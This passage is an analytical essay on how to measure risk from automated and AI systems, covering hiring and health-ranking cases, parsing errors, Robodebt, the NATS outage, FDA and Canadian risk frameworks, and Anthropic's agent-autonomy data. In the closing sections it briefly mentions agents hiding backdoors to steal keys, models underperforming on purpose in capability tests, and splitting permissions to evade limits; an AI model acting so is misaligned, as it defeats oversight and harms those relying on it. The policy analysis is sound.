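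In the order, the court allowed people over 40 to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. It treated scoring, sorting, ranking and screening applicants as a single alleged policy, and said the claims could go forward together no matter how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. This was a procedural decision with a low standard of proof. In an earlier ruling, the court had let the case proceed because Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, is "participating in the decision-making process" rather than applying employers' criteria by rote. A program that only applied an employer's own rule might therefore have been harder to sue over, even if it rejected the same people.

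No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is about whether its tools put some groups at a disadvantage in practice. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, including Black applicants, women and people with disabilities.

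Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers made all the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

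The comparison of employers is weaker evidence than it would be if it were based on rejection rates, because most applications fail whatever software the employer uses. BIN 1340 reports 27 million job offers for 356 million applications in 2024, or about one for every 13. If a tool halved someone's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, that person would still mostly get rejections or silence from both groups of employers. Detecting the difference would take data on many applicants, and Workday says that the data the parties have exchanged don't include anyone's age.

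The case matters in large part because it involves so many people. Workday put the number of applications rejected during the period covered by the age claim at about 1.1 billion, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. If a ranking had wrongly caused one in 10,000 of those rejections, the total would be 110,000. The real number could be zero, and many employers never switched on the disputed features.

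### An accurate ranking of the wrong thing

The best-known study of ranking in health care, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), found serious harm from a system that predicted quite accurately. A large US hospital used the system to help choose patients for a programme of extra care. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. The hospital automatically considered those above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

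The software didn't use race, but Black patients at the 97th percentile of its scores had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who only compared its predictions with later bills would have found little wrong.

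The cut-off made the consequences severe. Obermeyer's team calculated that if the hospital had given the automatic places to the sickest patients, the share of Black patients in them would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team contacted the developer, which confirmed the problem in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new score that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. They changed what the score measured and left the sorting as it was. The result comes from existing records, so it doesn't show how much healthier patients would have been under the new score.

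The error rate in the formula for expected harm depends on what counts as an error. The ranking had few errors as a prediction of cost but many as a guide to who needed care. Those errors were concentrated among people who already got less care, a group for whom cost was a poor proxy for need.

### Complicated scores behind simple lists

Ordering items by a given score is much simpler than also producing the scores, so whether ranking counts as a simple task depends on whether the description includes the scoring. A software seller can describe the same product as one that "sorts posts by score" or one that "decides which posts a user should see first."

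Systems that end by sorting a list can differ enormously in how they work. A language model with billions of parameters can produce the scores for a list that a clerk could have sorted by hand. The hospital's software used patients' insurance records, whereas a chronological feed needs only the time of each post.

None of these studies varied task complexity while keeping everything else the same. The comparison between algorithmic and chronological feeds comes closest, but the feeds differ in their ranking criteria as well as their complexity. A cleaner experiment would rank the same applicants for the same job with a two-line formula and with a language model, give both lists to similar recruiters, and compare who missed out and how good those applicants were. The language model might do better because it could recognise relevant experience that the formula ignores, but it might also introduce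 a preference that nobody could find by reading its instructions.

How much harm a bad ranking does depends on what the list is for, even when the sorting step is the same. If a post drops from third place to 300th, its author loses some readers. A patient who drops from just above a hospital's cut-off to just below it may not get a nurse who would have noticed their illness getting worse.

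## How errors in parsing, matching and sorting cause harm

Before software can rank job applicants, it usually has to sort the information in their CVs into fields, link each CV to the right person and file it under the right vacancy. The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks mainly covers work of this kind, which usually comes before anyone makes a judgment. An error at this stage can still decide the outcome, because every later step relies on the data it produces.

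### What the operations do

Parsing turns a document into named fields, such as "monthly income: 1,250". A parser can enter a wrong value, miss a value or invent one for a field that the document leaves blank. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) counts missed and invented values separately because the two errors carry different risks. Missing a degree on a CV hurts the applicant, while inventing one may hurt the employer.

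Matching means deciding whether two records concern the same person or thing. Detecting duplicates is matching within a single file. A strict rule misses true matches when someone misspells a name, and a loose rule links records that belong to different people. Twins who live together share a surname, a birth date and an address, so a program that compares only those three fields would treat their two benefit claims as one.

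In this section, sorting means putting items into categories, not ordering them. An office might sort its post into appeals, payments and general enquiries. If software files an appeal as a general enquiry, its deadline may pass before anyone reads it.

### How an error travels

Suppose a payslip shows a monthly income of €1,250 and a parser reads it as €7,250. A second program correctly finds that this figure is over the income limit for a benefit, and a third writes the refusal letter. An official who opens the case sees €7,250 on a form, while the payslip is in an archive. If the letter mentions only that the income is too high, the claimant may never learn that a program misread a digit.

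Automatic checks between programs often test only the format of the data, so they would accept €7,250 whether or not it was the correct amount. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on answering questions about texts by filling in forms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the required format 99.3% of the time, but only about 80% of its values exactly matched the correct answers. Some mismatches were harmless, such as "United States" where the answer was "American", and many questions required combining facts from different passages. Still, a format check would have passed nearly all of the wrong values.

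Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) found in *LLMStructBench* that prompts which made models produce validly formatted output more reliably also increased errors of meaning. This can make matters worse if an invalid file stops the process and gets someone's attention, while a wrong value does not. People could catch the wrong value, but they often don't check the output of easy tasks.

### Twenty fields at 99% accuracy

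Small error rates add up across the fields of a record, just as they do across the steps of a plan. If a parser reads each of 20 fields correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 82% of records (0.99²⁰) will have no errors. In an office with 100,000 records, about 18,000 would contain at least one mistake. To get 99% of records without errors, the parser would have to read each field correctly about 99.95% of the time.

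The share of records with an error depends on how the errors cluster, although the average is always 0.2 wrong fields per record. If no record had more than one error, 20% of records would have one. If all the errors came from a few unreadable scans with every field wrong, only 1% of records would have errors. When errors are independent, the share is close to the 20% maximum.

Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, a company that sells software for finding errors in AI output. In Goh and Mueller (2026), *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, they report accuracy both per field and per document, which makes it possible to test the assumption:

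| Model and task | Fields correct | Error-free documents expected if errors are independent | Error-free documents measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, financial texts (7 fields) | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, financial texts (7 fields) | 93.5% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, financial texts (7 fields) | 88.7% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-5, personal details (56 categories) | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |

For the financial texts, the share of documents without errors was almost exactly what we would expect if errors occurred independently. Errors in personal details clustered more, so more documents were error-free than independence would predict, but over half still had a mistake.

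Some parsing errors do no harm. If only one of the 20 fields decides a benefit claim, the parser puts about 1% of claims at risk of a wrong decision, even though about 18% contain an error. A misspelt street name may have no effect, or it may send the refusal letter to the wrong house.

### How often language models misread documents

On ordinary business documents, the best systems now get most values right. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Ferguson's test of the same name, used 370 documents such as tax forms and insurance claims. The top system, sold by the researchers' employer, LlamaIndex, scored 95.6% for accuracy, and a coding agent running GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those over 50 pages. General-purpose models often stopped before the end of a long list.

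In November the company published a harder test, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 generated documents designed to make current systems fail, with features such as custom terminology and diagrams. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 got 61% of them entirely right, and one running GPT-6 Astra got 59%. The documents contain over 1,400 values each on average, and one error fails the whole document, so the results are a poor guide to performance on a typical invoice.

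Ferguson and colleagues found that the number of fields and the length of the output predicted failure much better than the length of the document did. Models did best on loan agreements of 100 to 250 pages, where they had to extract only 13 kinds of field. None of the six models, all from early 2026 or before, produced a valid file for company financial reports, which had 369 kinds of field. This gives some support for using task complexity as a proxy, since the number of elements in a task is part of its complexity.

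But models can also do badly on short documents. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), only 49% of the values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from a set of receipts were correct. The model worked from text that other software had read off the receipts, so some of the errors may have come from that software. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several systems on bank cheques. The date was the hardest field for every commercial system, though most people would find it easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 990 dates, of which 304 were right, because it tended to list anything that looked like a date.

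The subject of the research also matters. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test on health-economics research, AI-assisted extraction got 73% of items right on average and no study entirely right. Roughly a quarter of the items about costs were wrong.

These measurements show how often a value is wrong, but not how the errors affect people. The best evidence of those effects comes from serious failures, most of which didn't involve AI.

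### A name on a sanctions list

The US Treasury keeps a list of people, including terrorists and drug traffickers, with whom American businesses may not deal. In 2002 the credit agency TransUnion began selling lenders an alert that used no AI and flagged customers whose names matched the list. An appeals court opinion, which TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court, describes what followed.

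The matching program compared only first and last names and accepted similar spellings, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes". For every other kind of data in its credit reports, TransUnion used at least one more identifier, such as a birth date or an address.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The dealer ordered a credit report, which carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched two people on the list. The report also showed that Ramirez was born in 1976, one of the listed men in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The salesman could have seen the difference, but he refused to check further and eventually sold the car to Ramirez's wife.

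When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, staff repeatedly told him there was no alert. The company then posted him a copy of his report with the alert removed, followed by a separate letter about the match, with no explanation of how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad because he was worried about what might happen.

TransUnion had by then tightened its rule to require identical names, which cut the rate of false matches from about 5% to about 0.5%. At that rate, a million checks would still produce about 5,000 false alerts. The company couldn't show that any alert it had sold was correct. When almost nobody in a population is on a list, most matches are wrong even if the matching rule is fairly accurate.

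Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters in the first seven months of 2011. During those months, TransUnion sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders, while the errors in the other 77% of files did not reach a lender. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2021 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could claim damages, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The ruling overturned most of a $40 million judgment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

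### Contracts marked for cancellation

An AI program was central to a review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The Trump administration had given agencies 30 days to review all their contracts, and the VA had tens of thousands. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote the first version of the program in a day or two. ProPublica (2025), a news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the program flagged.

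The program worked in two passes, which ProPublica describes in a separate analysis of its prompts:

1. A language model read the first 10,000 characters of a contract, roughly 2,500 words, and extracted details such as the contract's number and total value.
2. The model then used the same opening pages to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it.

In the first pass, which was ordinary parsing, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases.

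The second pass sorted each contract into one of two categories, but to do this well, the model would have needed to know what a hospital requires and which jobs its own staff could take over. It flagged one contract even though it had marked every field "not found". That contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA later cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It is unclear whether the program's errors caused any of these cancellations. The VA says staff reviewed each decision several times, and the engineer says the errors in the values were corrected. The models were already old in 2025, so the case is poor evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

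### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an automated calculation rather than AI, demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. According to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the process began by comparing tax records with the income people had declared to the welfare department. The comparison found 866,857 possible overpayments for three financial years from 2010–11.

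Before Robodebt, a mismatch of this kind led an official to look at the file. Under Robodebt, Austaxpolicy explains, the system often just spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the difference.

In an invented example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaged over the whole year, the A$26,000 in earnings comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the claimant appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the calculated debt is A$6,500, although the claimant owes nothing.

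The mistake in this example is to assume that people earn the same amount all year, which is least likely to be true of people who need benefits for part of it. A test of the program's matching and calculations would find no errors, because every figure is accurate, the records belong to the right person, and the arithmetic is correct.

People did find out about these debts, but they largely had to prove the figures wrong themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The government used debt collectors and could take tax refunds. The scheme faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to the commission's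 *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### One flight plan

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by Britain's aviation regulator, traces the failure step by step:

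1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.
2. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, converted the plan to another format and added extra waypoints, the named positions that mark a route.
3. NATS's software looked for the part of the route in UK airspace. It found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan.
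4. The first two candidates were not in the original plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
5. The software concluded that the flight left UK airspace long before entering it. To avoid sending bad data to controllers, it shut itself down.
6. The backup system received the same plan, made the same mistake and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

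Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which cut the rate from about 800 an hour to 60. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Airlines cancelled over 1,500 flights, according to Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK’s air traffic control outage*.

Here the software detected a problem, and nobody reported a safety incident from the failure. Most of the harm occurred because the software stopped processing plans altogether instead of setting one aside. The backup didn't help because it ran the same logic on the same data.

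The system had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018, according to The Stack. Its failure rate was therefore tiny, but the failure cost an average of about £5 to £7 per plan processed.

### Why most parsing does little harm

These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often parsing or matching causes harm. Most parsing and matching surely causes no harm. If software misreads the title of a library book or files a holiday photo under the wrong month, someone may lose a few minutes.

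People also make mistakes at this work, often many. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review in which people working alone to extract data from studies typically had error rates from 15% to over 40%. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a language model's output matched hospital records only about 84% of the time, but about 7.5% of the values that staff had routinely entered were themselves wrong.

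On easier material, a model can be both faster and more accurate than a person. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* compared the two on 40 invented patient letters with 14 fields each, though real letters are probably messier. The model got 99.5% of fields right in under four minutes, and the person got 98% right in over two hours. If errors were independent, the model would get about 93% of letters entirely right and the person about 75%.

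Many errors are easy to catch. A program can reject 31 February or an invoice whose items don't add up to the total. It can also run two models and compare their answers. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues found that at least one of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro was fully correct in over 95% of fields. A comparison would miss only errors that both models made in the same way. In the receipts study, values that the software could trace to a place in the document were correct 35 percentage points more often than values it couldn't trace, so an office could have people check the untraced ones. Goh and Mueller describe companies whose staff handle only the least trustworthy 1% to 5% of cases by hand.

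Exempting this work from heavy regulation saves a significant amount of money. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues note that in high-volume work, a difference of one cent per page may determine whether a project is worth doing. The person in the patient-letter study needed over three minutes per letter. If regulation led an office to recheck a million letters at that speed, the work would take about 56,000 hours, or more than 30 people working full-time for a year. Rechecking the holiday photos would be a waste even at a few seconds each.

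### What the harmful cases share

| Case | AI involved? | What the software ignored | What its output led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransUnion | No | Birth dates | A terrorist alert on a credit report |
| VA contracts | Yes | Everything after the first 10,000 characters | A place on a list for possible cancellation |
| Robodebt | No | When during the year people earned their income | A demand for money |
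| UK flight plan | No | Which of two places "DVL" meant | A shutdown of automatic processing |

In each case, the software ignored a detail that would have exposed the error. That detail was usually easy to get. Ramirez's birth date was in the same credit report as the alert, and the contract values were in public databases. Ignoring such details made each program easier to describe and probably easier to build. A simple task description can therefore be a sign that something important is missing.

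In these cases, serious consequences also followed with little or no rechecking of the original information. The VA review is a partial exception because staff did review the contracts, and the link between the program's errors and actual harm is also weakest there. This is some evidence that human review helps, although a rushed review may not.

Finally, one flaw could affect many people before anyone corrected it. Only one code in the flight plan was confused, but hundreds of thousands of passengers depended on the system.

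AI isn't one of the common features, and three of the four cases are evidence only about the consequences of such errors, not about how often AI makes them. The Robodebt commission warned that AI could make similar failures even more disastrous because of its speed and scale and because its errors are harder to trace, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission also thought that AI could improve government services if done well. A current language model that saw both birth dates would probably have noticed that Ramirez was not the man born in 1951, so a more complicated system might have done less harm than the simple one.

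## Measures that follow risk more closely

When a program misreads a payslip, the harm depends on whether a decision relies on the figure, how much that decision matters to the claimant, and whether anyone can reverse it. An assessor can ask about each directly, as some regulators already do. Other regulators judge risk by what a system is for, what it can access, or what its underlying model can do.

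### Influence and consequence

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the load on an artificial hip. The standard bases the evidence a model needs on how much a decision relies on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same idea in its advice to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The advice isn't binding, and it was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*.

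The first three of the FDA's seven steps produce a risk rating:

1. The company states the question that the AI model will help to answer.
2. It describes the model's role and any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. It rates the model's influence, which is the weight of its output relative to the other evidence, and the decision consequence. Together these give the "model risk".

The remaining steps deal with testing the model, and a higher rating means stricter tests and more paperwork.

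The FDA works through two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the choice. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the model risk is high.

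In the second case, an AI system checks a picture of every vial in a factory to see whether the vial contains the right amount of a drug. The consequence is again high, since a wrong amount could lead to dosing errors. But staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch, so the system's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

Task complexity plays no part in either rating. Judging whether a vial is full enough is a very simple task, but it still rates medium. The first system would still rate high if a formula with two blood values replaced the AI model.

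Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, adapt the ASME standard into a table for use in any sector:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

The table adds its two ratings rather than multiplying them. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, each cell depends only on the sum, which runs from 2 (low) to 6 (high). A program that decides the colour of a poster on its own therefore rates medium, the same as one with a small say in a cancer diagnosis. Multiplying realistic figures would give the two programs very different risks, because the consequences of decisions range from a few cents to many lives, and three levels can't represent that range.

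### Scoring by questionnaire

Canada uses a long questionnaire that relies less on an assessor's overall impression. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire, the Treasury Board's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. Each answer earns points. The questions cover, for instance, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, how long they last and whether the people affected are especially vulnerable. Some concern the algorithm itself, such as whether it is hard to explain, so something like complexity counts for a small part of the total.

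The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score. A second set of questions covers precautions, such as consulting outsiders and checking the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can take 15% off its raw score. The result falls into one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. The software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels.

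Suppose a system has a raw score of 54%, which puts it at level III. With enough precautions, the score falls to 0.85 × 54%, or about 46%, and the system drops to level II. The department no longer needs a person to make the final decision, even though the decision matters just as much to the people affected. That may be reasonable if the precautions reduce errors, but the department earns points for having a precaution whether or not it works well.

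Adding points can also give a low total to a system whose mistakes are irreversible, if it scores low on everything else. But this method lets two assessors compare their answers question by question, as they can with the FDA's seven criteria for laboratory tests.

### How well influence and consequence work

Influence and consequence do best on the first of the five tests for a proxy, because they correspond to two factors in the formula for expected harm: the share of uncaught errors that change an outcome, and severity. The error rate is left out deliberately, because the FDA uses the rating to decide how much evidence about errors to ask for, before anyone has that evidence. Leaving out the number of uses is harder to defend, because a model that five companies use for one decision each gets the same rating as a model that makes the same decision five million times.

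A weakness of these measures is that assessors can disagree. The FDA acknowledges that rating a model takes expertise and judgement, and recommends that companies discuss their ratings with it early. Such ratings can easily shift, as they do in Kandikatla and Radeljić. They first give credit approval as a use that typically needs a person to validate the output, which is their treatment for medium and medium-high risk. Later they rate loan approval as high risk, which calls for stricter control. They also rate the consequence of patient scheduling as low because a wrong appointment is merely inconvenient, which is true for most appointments but not for one for a patient with a suspicious lump.

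The easiest way to game the measure is to add another source of evidence that barely matters. The vial example shows that this could happen without bad intent. If one vial in a batch of 10,000 is underfilled, a random sample of 50 has a one-in-200 chance of including it. Sampling is good at revealing faults that affect the whole batch, but the AI system is almost the only safeguard against a single bad vial, so the label "low influence" understates its role.

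A company can also lower the rating by adding a human reviewer. The hiring experiment in which people followed a biased AI in up to 90% of cases suggests that a system rated as having low influence can still have high influence in practice. Reviewers can also make decisions worse. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.54 where the AI was better than the people. Where the people were better, working with AI improved the results. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch a rare, disastrous error.

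Whether a system's influence can be rated before it is in use depends on who rates it. In the FDA's procedure, the rater is the company that will rely on the output, and in Canada it is the department that will make the decisions, so both can describe their own plans. Under the EU's AI Act, the rater is usually the provider, which may not know its customers' plans.

### Lists of uses

An assessor needs much less information to compare a system's intended purpose with a list of sensitive uses, such as Annex III of the AI Act or Colorado's list of consequential decisions.

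Such a list is a way to assess consequences once for a whole category, so that each provider doesn't have to. When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III of the AI Act, Article 7 requires it to consider how severe the possible harm is, how many people it could affect, how much they depend on the outcome and how easily anyone could correct or reverse that outcome, but not how complex the task is.

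Lists do well on two of the five tests. A provider can check a list before it writes any code, and two lawyers will usually agree on whether a system for scoring loan applicants is on it. Lists do less well on the consequences of error, because a category has to cover both trivial and serious cases. "Recruitment" includes software that picks a hospital's next head surgeon and software that sends every applicant the same acknowledgement. The EU uses the Article 6(3) filter to remove the trivial cases, so the filter's weaknesses come partly from the breadth of the list.

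The FDA's guidance narrows its scope differently, by excluding AI that a drug company uses for internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting documents, provided that this use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A company that used AI to copy trial results into a table would find it hard to claim this exemption, since a wrong number could make the study unreliable. Under Article 6(3), however, copying data into a table is close to the standard example of an exempt task.

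The more serious weakness is that Annex III has gaps. It covers neither social media feeds nor image editors such as Grok's. Legislators can add a use only after they think of it, and they often think of it because it has already hurt someone.

General-purpose models widen the gaps. Wang and colleagues point out that one model may screen tenants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code, with each use raising different concerns. They still prefer rules about uses and their effects to rules about models. They also recommend that regulators look at the whole chain of events leading to a harm, since the easiest place to prevent it may not be the AI system. For example, a bank can stop some fraud by delaying large transfers to new accounts, whichever model wrote the fraudulent email.

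### What an agent can reach and what it can undo

A list is less useful for an AI agent, because its owner can give it a new purpose with one sentence. What it can do is still limited by its tools and permissions. An assessor can go through these one by one and ask:

- What is the worst thing the agent could do with this tool in a single action?
- Can someone undo it, and would they notice in time?
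- Does a person have to approve the action first?

Permission to send emails makes an agent riskier without making the emails any more complex to write. An agent that only drafts emails can do little harm until somebody sends one, but an agent that can send them can immediately leak a customer's data, and no one can reliably recall the message.

A system's access can also set an upper limit on the harm it can do, which an error rate can't. If a company's bank rejects any payment that would take an agent's account over €5,000 for the day, the company can't lose more than that per day through the account, however badly the model behaves. This holds even if nobody understands the model, as long as the agent can't change the limit.

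Two frameworks treat complexity as one property among several. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. Tomašev and colleagues (2026), who study how people and AI agents should delegate work, list complexity alongside properties such as criticality, verifiability and reversibility. Neither framework combines the properties into one score. This makes them less convenient for a regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer, but it also means that a task's simplicity can't offset its irreversibility.

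### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The largest dataset on what agents can reach and undo comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) that its customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's own model, Claude, read each call in context and rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means that nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and a 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

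Most actions were low-risk. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

That 0.8% is a share of actions, not jobs, and it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. If an agent took 100 actions to finish a job and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Anthropic can't calculate it because it couldn't link separate calls into jobs.

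Risk and autonomy didn't go together very closely. These are some of the groups at the extremes:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a backdoor in software to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Looking up patients' medical records and displaying them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
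| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Looking up a record is one of the simplest things software does, yet it ranks among the riskiest groups of tasks because of what the record contains. Checking that systems are running is also simple, but its risk score is almost the lowest possible. Autonomy alone is also a poor guide to risk, since the most autonomous agents include both agents that steal access keys and agents that send reminders.

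The scores depend heavily on Claude's judgement, since Anthropic gave it no strict criteria for each level. Anthropic therefore uses them to compare actions, not as exact measurements. A risk of 2.2 for unsupervised cryptocurrency trading seems low if the money is real. Anthropic can't tell whether it is, and it believes that many of the most alarming actions, including much of the data theft, were security tests. Claude also tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. The sample covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where testing work and reversing mistakes are easier than in most fields.

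One result gives some support to using task complexity as a proxy for risk. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. In either case, complex tasks would give people fewer chances to catch errors before they take effect.

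The study also shows that a provider can't simply declare an agent's autonomy in advance, because users can supervise the same product, with the same permissions, quite differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so many had probably moved from approving actions to watching for trouble.

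By the five tests, access is a strong measure for agents. It limits how severe a failure can be, an administrator can read most of it from a settings page before the agent starts, and two administrators should get the same answer. Reversibility takes more judgement. A deleted file is recoverable if there is a backup and someone notices before the backup expires, and a payment is recoverable if the recipient is honest. Usually only the deployer, not the model's developer, knows these things. People are most likely to game the measure by splitting permissions among several agents that are each harmless alone but can pass requests to one another.

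### Training compute and dangerous abilities

Use and access describe a system in its setting, whereas training compute describes only the model inside it. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 3.6 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model is harmless. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The EU thus uses compute to decide which models to examine first, and allows better evidence to be considered afterwards.

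Compute can be measured early and is hard to game, but its link to harm is much weaker. Wang and colleagues explain that regulators use it anyway because a model that can do almost anything has no purpose that a rule could refer to. Its uses share only technical features, such as size and compute. They call rules based on these features "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The measure also misses the computing power a model uses after training to reason for longer about a question.

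Tests of dangerous abilities measure something one step closer to harm. Evaluators choose a task that a criminal or a rogue AI would need to do, such as finding an exploitable flaw in widely used software. They give the model good tools, measure how often it succeeds and compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels work like this, and METR used task length in a similar way in its argument about takeover risk.

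Such tests are a better guide to the risk of misuse than an error rate is. But Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are only inputs to an estimate of risk. The estimate also depends on who would use the ability, which targets they would choose and what defences they would meet. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, and which side benefits more depends partly on who gets it first.

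Ability tests also cost far more than calculating compute, and their scores can be too low if the evaluators use poor tools or the model underperforms on purpose. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, which shows that the model can do the task. Someone else may still get a working attack from a model that didn't write one in testing.

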